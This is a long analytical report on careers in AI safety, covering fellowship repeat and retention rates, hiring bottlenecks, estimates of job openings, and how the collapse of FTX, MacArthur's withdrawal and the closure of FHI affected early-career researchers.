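| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
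| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The rows add up to 665 profiles, presumably because a few people appear under two programmes. The bottom few programmes are too small to say much about.

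ERA's fellows were about three times as likely as MATS's to do another fellowship afterwards (17 of 84, compared with 15 of 218), a gap too large to be due to chance. Clay concluded that ERA may be a feeder for other programmes. He expected this to surprise people, because ERA is about as competitive as most of the others.

Programme extensions may explain part of the gap. Most MATS fellows continue into the programme's own extension, so a fellow who needs six more months can often get them without enrolling anywhere else. An ERA fellow in the same position might go to GovAI, which Clay would count as a second fellowship. If Clay had also counted extensions, MATS would probably have had the highest repeat rate of the nine.

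Clay also counted direct moves between pairs of programmes, in either direction. On the technical side, MATS had 13 with SPAR, 9 with AI Safety Camp and 7 with ARENA. These are mostly preparatory programmes, so it makes sense that people pass through them on the way to MATS. GovAI had the same numbers of moves (13, 9 and 7) with ERA, IAPS and Talos, although Clay had only about half as many profiles for GovAI as for MATS. Like GovAI, these three programmes are meant to lead directly to a job.

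### The missing profiles

Clay estimates that his dataset covers between a third and a half of all alumni. That estimate seems about right, or slightly low. His 218 MATS profiles are 49% of the 446 alumni cited in The Cognitive Revolution's interview, and his 67 Pivotal profiles are 52% of the 129 alumni that Pivotal reports over seven cohorts.

Profiles, like surveys, probably under-represent people who leave the field. A reader who noticed the gap in the MATS numbers suggested that leavers tend to drop the fellowship from their profiles, and that some senior safety researchers may remove it to avoid messages from strangers. The reader thought leavers were probably the larger group.

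This matters most for Clay's estimate that roughly 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and judging by eye whether each person's job counted. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he hadn't had a formal one. He also agreed that it would be surprising if all nine programmes kept as many people as MATS says it does. If the dataset covers 45% of alumni and only 60% of the others have stayed, the true rate would be 69%.

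The repeat rates could be too high or too low. Leavers missing from the dataset make them too high, since people who have left the field rarely enrol in another safety fellowship. But the dataset includes current fellows, who have had no chance to do another one yet, and Clay notes that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes, both of which make the rates too low. Among fellows who finished at least a year ago, the true share who go on to another fellowship could well be above 11%.

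### A longer transition or a queue

Clay wrote that having over 10% of fellows do another fellowship "doesn't feel enormously efficient". Several readers disagreed. One saw a fellowship as money and mentorship for changing careers, and thought it natural that some people need three months, others need six, and some never make the change. Another compared repeat fellows to undergraduates who do several internships, and reported that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. A lawyer or biologist who wants to do AI research may well need more than ten weeks to become employable, and in that case a second fellowship is worth funding.

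Alternatively, these people may already be employable. They may have finished their project, found nobody hiring juniors, and taken a second fellowship because the stipend pays the rent while they wait. One reader wondered how many fellows come back mainly for the funding and would be better served by a grant.

If repeat fellows are still learning, they should mostly move from easier programmes to harder ones and then stop, whereas if they are waiting for jobs, they should also move sideways, and become more common as fellowships grow faster than jobs. Clay's data partly fit both explanations. ERA fellows who go on to GovAI may be moving up, since one former applicant perceived GovAI and MATS as more senior than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. But 12 of GovAI's own fellows went on to another fellowship, which is odd if GovAI is near the top. Clay did not break his figures down by year, so we can't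 tell from them whether repeats are becoming more common.

Profiles also don't record rejections. A programme could learn more by asking each incoming repeat fellow how many jobs they had applied for since their previous fellowship.

### The comparison with postdocs

Zsolt Kelly-Bene takes the second reading further by comparing people starting out in AI safety with postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and move between fixed-term contracts while competing for a few permanent posts. Just as a postdoc on a third contract is still working in science, someone who goes from ERA to GovAI and then lives on a six-month grant is still working in AI safety, and every retention survey will count them as a success. Kelly-Bene suggests that a retention rate of 80% may mostly reflect people moving between temporary positions.

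He made the comparison in a discussion of mental health, to argue that ordinary job insecurity might explain some of the strain in the field. Whether the comparison holds depends on the labour market. He points out that 63% of past MATS fellows had applied for money to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme, and that most now take the extension. He also cites a MATS follow-up of one extension cohort, in which a third were doing independent research about five months later and 17% had no job. He thinks safety researchers are worse off than postdocs in one respect, because fellowships and grants often run for months, while postdoc contracts usually run for years. He concedes that some of the fellowships pay well.

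*There should be more AI safety orgs* made the same underlying complaint when MATS was still called SERI MATS. It argued that the field was turning away many great people, that independent research was only a temporary solution for a few of them, and that almost nobody with a family or an existing career would take the risk. If that is right, a field that relies on short grants loses these people in particular, and many of them will be the experienced people it says it needs.

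Kelly-Bene is right that a retention rate can't distinguish a permanent job from a third fellowship. It is much less clear whether most of the people who stay are moving from one fellowship to another. The extension follow-up covered 18 people, so the 17% without a job were three people. In Clay's data, only 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship. In MATS's 2024 survey, more respondents worked or interned at an organisation than did independent research.

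A growing field will also have many people in temporary positions, even if all of them eventually find permanent ones. If a field grows by 25% a year, at least a fifth of the people in it arrived within the past year, and newcomers nearly everywhere start on short contracts. Academia as a whole grows far more slowly, so a large number of postdocs is better evidence that people are struggling to move into permanent posts. Showing the same for AI safety would require following people for several years to see whether their contracts get longer.

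Nobody seems to have done this. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has been collecting something close to a census of the field since 2024, but Kelly-Bene could not find any published results on employment status. In the meantime, programmes could report their retention rate together with the share of alumni who have at least a year left on their current contract or grant.

### Too few people to supervise juniors

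Junior posts depend on supervisors as well as money. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they hire and why. At technical organisations, the main bottleneck was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to take any on. It then hires people who need almost no supervision, who in practice are already senior.

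This limit affects fellowships less. A MATS fellow may get as little as 12 hours with a mentor over the whole programme, while a junior employee needs attention every week. A senior researcher can therefore have time to mentor several fellows a year but not to supervise one junior employee. This may be why the field has found it much easier to add fellowships than entry-level jobs.

Managers rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong reference from someone they trust, because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision time. Ordinary academic references count for little, since professors routinely describe their students as brilliant. Fellows with well-known mentors therefore have an advantage, while equally good fellows with little-known mentors may be no more likely to be hired than before the fellowship.

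Some larger organisations had enough supervisors, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring. The frontier AI companies distinguish between safety researchers, who test new ideas, and engineers, who build those ideas into products. They fill the engineering posts largely from their own staff, who already know the company's systems. A fellowship is poor preparation for these posts because the work demands years of experience in industry and nobody can practise it outside such a company.

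AI tools are making things harder for juniors. Some teams at frontier companies told Teichman that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they could spot badly designed code, which juniors tended to accept and somebody then had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, the ability to pick promising questions without being told.

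AI tools could also lead organisations to hire more juniors, because a junior who can ask an AI system for help might need less of a supervisor's time. The managers did not report this, but their comments are a year old and AI tools have improved a great deal since, so both effects may be larger now.

The interviewees proposed six remedies. Three would help organisations judge candidates: longer evaluation periods, four-week work trials that would let them see four or five times as many people, and a standard written assessment from each fellow's mentor. The other three would train fellows better, for example by placing them in government offices or letting them work in large shared codebases. The mentor's assessment looks the easiest to introduce, and programmes could start using it right away. But judging candidates better mostly changes which junior gets a post. It adds posts only where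 an organisation has room to hire but is afraid of choosing badly.

MATS describes the work as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews on governance than on technical research. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report on the same subject had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked.

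### Experienced applicants are waiting too

A separate round of interviews in 2026 suggests that experienced professionals from elsewhere often aren't welcome in AI safety, though they ought to be if the field is short of senior people. The interviews covered 18 professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, and 7 people who run organisations or match candidates with jobs. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, in areas such as law, government, technology and healthcare. Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had attempted.

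One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. An interviewee said that hiring staff spent 30 seconds on each CV. A candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including a work trial and two work tests totalling eight hours. Seven of the professionals had reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable, and alumni of transition programmes said that many of their classmates had given up and gone elsewhere.

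These interviewees were not a representative sample. Most got in touch after reading an earlier article about how hard it is to enter the field, which will have attracted people with a grievance. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found a job from those still looking. Hiring managers had complaints of their own, including large numbers of AI-written applications and candidates with impressive CVs who did badly in work trials.

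Still, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance immediately, and some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. That caution is understandable when a bad hire could do real damage in a small team, but it is harder to defend in a field whose members believe they have only a few years, because work also goes undone every month a post is empty.

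Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked how a field can be neglected if every job in it attracts hundreds of people with top credentials. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that people with good credentials often lack the specific skills and knowledge of the field that a role requires, and that organisations lack the management capacity to take on more people. This fits what Teichman heard. A lawyer with 20 years of practice is senior, but can't supervise an experiment on a language model.

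Some of the empty posts are for generalists, such as programme managers and chiefs of staff. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz (2026) reports that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people, while a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom between none and five are qualified. The article also announces a residency to train generalists, so it is partly an advertisement. But if the claim is even roughly true, some fellows who can't find research jobs could stay in the field as generalists. MATS (2026) has added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn fellowship, which should help a few of them.

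Some of these jobs are also very competitive. Kidd estimates that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations roles. He also doubts that AI safety has the second-tier employers that other competitive fields have. Someone rejected by Google can try other large technology companies, but he thinks the best option for many people rejected by safety organisations is a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job that builds their skills. People who take such a job are following good advice, but they leave the field, at least for a while.

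### How many openings for how many fellows?

A rough calculation of how tight the job market might be needs an estimate of how many people work in the field, and published estimates differ a lot. A 2025 count estimated the staff of each known AI safety organisation from its website and found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and other work. A researcher at a university centre objected that the count misses many academics and had listed 10 people at a centre with about 18. Somebody at another centre thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in the count. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 people.

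Topaz projects that 20 research programmes will offer between 2,000 and 2,500 places in 2026. The projection is based partly on private information and on extrapolation from figures that end in late 2024. It covers more than the paid full-time fellowships because it includes part-time remote programmes such as SPAR, but it leaves out newer programmes such as the pilot that OpenAI (2026) is running from September 2026 to February 2027.

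Suppose there are 2,000 posts, that the number grows by 30% a year, and that 10% of the people in them leave the field each year. Then:

openings = posts × (growth + turnover) = 2,000 × (0.30 + 0.10) = 800

If organisations hired nobody else, 800 openings would be enough for 35% of the 2,300 fellows. Turnover here means people leaving the field altogether, because someone who moves from one safety organisation to another vacates one post and fills another, adding no opening overall.

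Only the number of fellows comes directly from a published projection. The figure of 2,000 posts is the low end of Kidd's range. The 30% growth rate is a guess between two figures from the 2025 count. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year on a curve fitted to data since 2010, while the total grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. The 10% turnover is an assumption, since nobody has measured it.

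| Change to the assumptions | Openings | Share of 2,300 fellows who could get one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 35% |
| 1,100 posts | 440 | 19% |
| 4,000 posts | 1,600 | 70% |
| 20% growth | 600 | 26% |
| 20% turnover | 1,000 | 43% |
| Half the openings go to people who are not fellows | 400 | 17% |

The size of the field matters most and is the least certain of the published figures. The change in the last row may be the most realistic, because organisations say they prefer people who need little supervision. With the other assumptions unchanged, the field would have to grow by 105% in a year to have a post for every fellow.

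However, fewer than 2,300 people are looking for a post straight away. Many fellows are students who will return to a degree, some are on leave from a job, and others are counted twice because they are on their second fellowship of the year. If only half of the 2,300 want a post now, 800 openings would be enough for 70% of them.

But some people who miss out keep looking. In the base case, 1,500 fellows finish 2026 without a post. If half of them are still looking a year later, they would compete with another 2,300 fellows for 1,040 openings. The share who succeed would be 34%, no better than before, even though the field has grown by 30%.

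A retention rate near 80% is consistent with these numbers because it describes earlier fellows, who came out of much smaller cohorts, and includes people on doctorates, grants and extensions, none of whom needed an opening. The 2026 cohorts are larger, so either a smaller share of fellows will stay or a larger share will rely on temporary funding. If a programme reports 80% for these cohorts too, a funder should ask how many of the retained fellows are on another fellowship.

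## Three losses of funding: FTX, MacArthur and the Future of Humanity Institute

Temporary funding keeps people in the field only while it lasts. Three large sources of money or posts for existential-risk research have disappeared since 2020. FTX's philanthropic fund collapsed within days, the MacArthur Foundation phased out its nuclear-risk funding over about three years, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed even though donors were willing to fund it. The sums and dates are fairly clear, but it is much less clear what happened to the people.

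### The Future Fund's promises

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its June 2022 update, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for work on AI and 30 for biological risk and recovery from catastrophes. Most of the money went to large grants, but nearly half of the grants were for less than $50,000.

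| Size of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 | $2 million | $17,000 |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | $20 million | $196,000 |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | $109 million | $2.7 million |

Many of the small grants went to newcomers. More than 20 university students each received $3,000 to $20,000 to spend a summer on research, mainly in AI safety. The fund also made more than 30 grants, of up to $175,000, for training or career changes.

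The fund distributed much of this money through more than 100 people to whom it had given budgets. One of them came across a paper by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a grant for Leach to work full-time on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it over a pending offer from a law firm. The fund tells this story to illustrate its speed, but the grant also seems to have changed Leach's career.

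On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund's whole team resigned. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, found one person who had to stop work because of the collapse. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. He may have gone back later, and the subject of his thesis doesn't show whether he was working on existential risk.

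Grantees who had already received their money might have to give it back. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments they received in the 90 days before the filing, which here meant since mid-August. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, without mentioning the Future Fund specifically. Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen grantees had contacted, told Howcroft in April that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. But FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to bring a claim. A researcher with a $30,000 grant in the bank could hardly spend it on rent while they might still have to repay it, so even a grant that had arrived might not fund any research.

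One student who was trying to return more than $150,000 told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had probably received between $10,000 and $50,000. That estimate seems high, because the fund had made only 119 grants below $50,000 by June, and not all of them went to students. But the fund continued to make grants after June, and some organisations had planned to pass on part of their grants.

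### Who stepped in

Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative funder, but its own assets had shrunk. Its *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024* records that its available assets fell by half, then recovered to about three quarters of their original value. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, which it published as FTX was failing, announced a pause of about a month on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and community building. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and still consider urgent requests, but it expected to be more selective afterwards because more people would be competing for less money.

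Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees in those areas, including people who wanted to set their grants aside in case they had to repay them. It promised to consider the value of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications.

Commenters disagreed about how much of the Future Fund's work was worth rescuing. One argued that if the bottom fifth of the projects weren't good enough, they should close, perhaps with three months' funding to help people move on. Another thought that money would now do an unusual amount of good, since the people, the ideas and much of the vetting were already in place.

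Both points are reasonable for large projects. The second seems stronger for small grants to individuals, because the sums were low. The 119 grants below $50,000 totaled about $2 million, or 1.5% of what the fund had given away by June. A funder could have replaced all of them for six months and decided later which were good.

Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 for the career transitions of individual grantees, but it did not publish how many people received the money. At $17,000 each, the average for a small Future Fund grant, it would have reached about 44 people, and at $50,000 each, about 15. The total also doesn't show how many grantees moved to other work in the field and how many left it. Five months after the call, a commenter asked how many grants it had led to and got no reply in the comments.

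### Why short grants are the most exposed

A researcher on a six-month grant has to find new money twice a year, so even a brief shortage is likely to catch them. If grants end at a steady rate through the year, the share of people whose money runs out during a shortage is:

share = length of the shortage ÷ length of the grant

with a maximum of 100%.

| Length of grant or contract | One-month pause | Six-month shortage |
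|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 100% |
| 1 year | 8% | 50% |
| 3 years | 3% | 17% |

This assumes that grants already running are safe, but the Future Fund's were not. Kettnaker had planned for four years and lost his funding in the second month.

People on the shortest grants also have the least to fall back on. An employer can use its reserves for a few months or move someone to another project, but an independent researcher has neither option. The Future Fund gave Cornell University $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. A professor who loses a grant like that normally still has a salary, but the students may not. When a funder becomes more selective, it also tends to drop people with short track records first, because it has little evidence to judge them by.

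Early-career people on short grants were very probably hit hardest, but this is an inference from how grants work. Howcroft names one student who left, which isn't enough to show how common such departures were or whether older researchers fared better.

### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

Some of these people could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects. It is part of EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. The share of applications it funded rose from 16% to 30%, and the later period included the first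 four months after FTX failed.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) ran short of money later in 2023. EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* reports that Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the LTFF was on course to fund far fewer. EA Funds hoped to raise about $2.7 million for the LTFF over six months.

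FTX was only part of the cause. EA Funds explained that Open Philanthropy had stopped guaranteeing it a fixed amount and would instead give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund, so each fund had to raise $1.75 million from other donors to get the full match. EA Funds itself wanted to become more independent of other organisations, which is sensible for a fund that relies heavily on one donor. But finding new donors takes time, and applicants bore some of the risk in the meantime.

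By 13 September Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, thought the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, although it could still use more well. Yet in November Parikh (2023), in *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants*, described invented applications representing the most promising ones the fund was turning down for lack of money. Both statements could be true if the emergency had passed but the fund was still more selective than its managers liked. Both also come from people who were raising money, which is a reason to discount claims of a shortage a little.

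It isn't clear how many rejected applicants left the field. Some may have stayed in it because they had a job or found another funder, and even in its generous year the fund left 615 applications unfunded.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear risk

Nuclear researchers had much more warning. In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, announced that it would stop making grants on nuclear risk after 2023. It had spent $100 million on the subject between 2015 and 2020, or about $17 million a year. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support over three decades at $460 million. Its departure removed roughly half of all philanthropic funding for nuclear security. Some organisations had relied on MacArthur for a major share of their budgets.

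The MacArthur Foundation explained in *Hard choices and inspiring creativity* that it ended the funding because it had no "line of sight" to its ambitious goals within the time it had set itself. The decision had little to do with how well any particular organisation was doing, so a young analyst could have done excellent work and still lost the grant that paid for it.

MacArthur eased its exit with 52 closing grants totalling about $30 million, according to *Nuclear Challenges capstone evaluation and learning synthesis*. Part of the money was meant to bring new people into the field. MacArthur Foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* announced an initial $2.7 million for diversity and new voices, and MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges capstone’s final grantees* lists the Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which supports early-career people,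 among the recipients. The foundation was right to consider newcomers, but they were entering a field whose largest private funder was about to leave, and a fellowship is of limited use if the organisations that might hire its graduates are cutting their budgets.

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated the remaining gap at about $5 million a year. This is small next to MacArthur's $17 million because Toma allowed for new funders, such as Longview Philanthropy. But in the same month, the Future Fund listed a $15 million grant to Longview for its own grantmaking on nuclear weapons policy and other subjects. Part of the expected replacement for MacArthur therefore depended on FTX, which failed five months later. It isn't clear whether Longview had already received the money or later had to return any of it, but the true gap may well have been larger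 than Toma estimated.

New funding would be hard to find. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, work on peace receives less than 1% of all charitable giving, although the number of funders interested in nuclear risk seemed to be rising.

This report has no documented case of a young nuclear analyst who left the field because MacArthur withdrew its funding, and the foundation's lists name organisations, not their employees. A slow withdrawal would also leave few visible departures. With nearly three years' notice, a think tank can let fixed-term contracts run out and not replace a junior analyst who goes to graduate school. A graduate who would have got that post in 2024 then does something else. If this is what happened, surveys of people who used to work on nuclear risk would miss most of the loss, because most of the people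 affected never entered the field.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it did much of the early research on existential risk. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

In 2018 FHI started the Research Scholars Programme, which let promising young researchers work at the institute for two years. Nine people started in the first round, from about 150 applicants, and ten in the second, from about 250. Unlike a ten-week fellowship, two years at a research institute gives people time to abandon a bad first project. The programme was also close to the kind of supervised junior post that is now scarce.

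Ten scholars left in autumn 2020, and Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight:

- Cassidy Nelson, Chris van Merwijk and Max Daniel took or continued in posts at FHI.
- Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to do a doctorate at Oxford, and would be affiliated with FHI.
- Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which works on forecasting and estimation.
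- Ashwin Acharya joined a Washington research centre on security and emerging technology.
- Carina Prunkl became a postdoc at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI.
- Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics.

The first five probably count as staying in the field, and whether the other three do depends on what they worked on. The remaining two scholars did not want their plans made public. The share who stayed in the field when they left the programme is therefore between 50% and 100%. Since the scholars had finished a programme of fixed length, their placements don't show how the institute's later troubles affected anyone.

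Some of the eight were still at risk after they moved on. Four still had ties to FHI, which closed less than four years later, and Gooen's institute received $200,000 from the Future Fund in 2022. People who move between organisations in a small field can remain dependent on the same few funders and institutions.

FHI had money when its troubles began. Open Philanthropy had awarded it £13.3 million in 2018, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records another £1,298,023 in May 2020 to hire future scholars. But FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had to approve its appointments. Starting in 2020, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg reports that a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent because of the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments. FHI's administrators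 once counted 308 emails to get a single small grant into its account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

The freeze closed off entry routes into the field as well as jobs. In August 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute's *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like* announced that applications for a third group of scholars were open, but by January 2021 the programme could not recruit. The institute's six-week summer fellowship took 27 people in 2020, about as many as ERA takes now. It did not open for applications in 2021, according to the institute's *Summer Research Fellowship*.

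In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and admits that his history is not unbiased. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group in the same faculty, was able to hire during at least part of the freeze, so the dispute seems to have concerned FHI in particular. Some people had other reasons to leave. One researcher who arrived in October 2021 soon went part-time to work for an organisation with a clearer strategy, and later resigned from FHI, partly because it lacked management and support.

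According to Sandberg, FHI lost its lead researchers because of the freeze, along with a promising group of junior ones, "who have gone on to great things". He is an affectionate former colleague, and he doesn't say how many left or where they went. Some clearly stayed in the field. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became GovAI. Counting everyone who left FHI would therefore greatly overstate how many left the field. The missing third group of scholars is a better measure of the damage. The programme had planned to take about eight people in that round and more in later years, but their careers can't be traced because FHI never appointed them.

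### Funding in 2026

Money for AI safety training now looks much easier to get than it did in 2023. MATS and ERA have both expanded, and GovAI's recent job advertisement, *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, describes an organisation growing quickly "with funding in place to keep doing so". But GovAI receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 fellowship places, so its growth hasn't made entry easier.

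These signs come from organisations that are doing well, since an organisation that has just lost its main grant doesn't advertise for staff. They also concern training programmes more than the independent researchers they train. A fellowship may have two years of funding while its alumni live on six-month grants from other funders.

Job prospects are probably worse outside AI, since someone who trained in nuclear risk or climate change can't count on the growth of AI safety to provide work.

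The field also still relies on a few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was FHI's most important funder, supported the Long-Term Future Fund, and provided emergency money after FTX collapsed. It has since paid for ERA's expansion. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. A fellow who moves from ERA to a grant and then to a small research organisation may therefore have, in effect, the same donor throughout, even though the employer or sponsor changes each time.

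AI companies now offer some alternatives, including safety fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI, so newcomers no longer depend entirely on philanthropy. But a second source of money protects people only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose two funders each have a 10% chance of making deep cuts in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance that both make deep cuts that year is about 1%, but if both funders depend on the same share prices, it could be nearly 10%. Something like this happened in 2022, when FTX collapsed and a fall in technology shares, including Meta's, reduced Open Philanthropy's assets. Company fellowships and philanthropy based on technology fortunes could easily shrink at the same time, and people with the shortest grants would probably be affected first.

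## Fellows who move to AI companies and other outside work

A fellow whose grant runs out can usually earn a living elsewhere. People who can train language models and test how they behave are useful to AI companies, software firms and start-ups, and many fellows could also start a doctorate unrelated to existential risk. Some take these options because they can't find safety work, while others could have stayed in the field but preferred another offer.

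### What the other offers provide

Fellowship stipends are modest. MATS paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and its winter 2027 stipend works out at about $6,900 a month. Nearly a third of early alumni would have taken part without a stipend, but going unpaid for a summer at 23 is much easier than living on short grants at 30 with a child.

AI companies can also offer employees shares in the company, which non-profits can't. Employees usually own these shares only once they "vest", after a set time at the company, so the cost of leaving depends heavily on the date. Antonin (2026) recounts in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Most people would have waited. A fellow who plans to gain experience at a company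 for a year or two and then return to a non-profit may find that another vesting date is always a few months away.

A non-profit that tries to compete on salary has to raise pay for many people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose it employs 20 researchers, two of whom are about to leave for better pay. Raising everyone's salary by $50,000 costs $1 million a year and keeps at most two people who would have left, so each one costs at least $500,000 a year. Raising only those two salaries costs $100,000 a year, but the other 18 will soon learn that they can get a raise by threatening to leave.

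Pay is rarely the only reason fellows move to AI companies. One MATS alumnus, who was pausing a doctorate to join a safety team at Anthropic, hoped to do alignment research that would influence policy there and elsewhere. They also wanted experience with the most capable models and with engineering at a large AI company, and mentioned savings last. Another alumnus thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Even a small safety organisation that can match the salary can't easily offer that kind of training.

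The companies also recruit people well past the fellowship stage. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes nearly seven years at the funder, where he eventually led the team that investigated its main beliefs about AI. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang, who led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, both later went to OpenAI. All three continued to work on safety, so they would not count as losses in any retention rate. But each move can leave a smaller organisation with one fewer person who could supervise juniors.

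### How many alumni work on capabilities

The best-known figure comes from the 2024 MATS survey, in which 1.4% of respondents (one person) reported working on AI capabilities. MATS first published the figure as 7%, or five people. It then removed two people who had not finished the programme before winter 2023–24, and so were outside the survey's scope, and two who had replied late. Including the two late replies would have raised the share to 4.1%.

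This figure depends on one person, so it is weak evidence, and it could be too low. Someone building more powerful models has an obvious reason to ignore a questionnaire from a safety programme. If 10% of the 85 people who did not reply were working on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. MATS describes its 2025 survey as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and the same was probably true of the 2024 survey.

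The respondents also classified their own work. One of the three who ticked the capabilities box told MATS they were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. That is clearly capabilities work, but many jobs at AI companies are harder to classify. An engineer who makes models follow instructions more reliably could honestly tick either box, and most people would probably tick alignment when MATS is asking.

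Christopher Clay's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles he collected, is higher. He found that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. This could be too low because his data probably under-represent leavers, and because it leaves out capabilities work at smaller companies and start-ups. It could also be too high because job titles don't always show who works on safety. The alumnus who joined Anthropic to do alignment research had the title "Member of Technical Staff", and Clay may have counted similar people as working on something else. Some of the 30 may also do legal, policy or security work that doesn't make models more powerful. When a reader asked for a breakdown by company and role, Clay offered to look again.

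A third figure suggests that both estimates are low. In an online discussion of the programme, someone at MATS wrote that, according to its career data, eight alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 75% of alumni work in safety, as MATS now advertises, about 9% work on capabilities, which is more than six times the share in the survey. This is only a rough check, because the ratio and the 75% figure may use different definitions and dates.

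Most people who leave the field seem to go somewhere other than frontier AI companies. Clay estimated that about 80% of fellows work in AI safety and 4.5% work in non-safety roles at those companies, which leaves roughly 15% doing something else. The MATS figures leave about 16% in the last group. These people may be writing ordinary software, studying for an unrelated degree or looking for work, and far less is known about them than about the few who join Anthropic or OpenAI.

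### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu announced a start-up called Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. In 2022 he had co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. His two co-founders at Mechanize, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had also worked at Epoch AI. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) covered the hostile reaction to the announcement.

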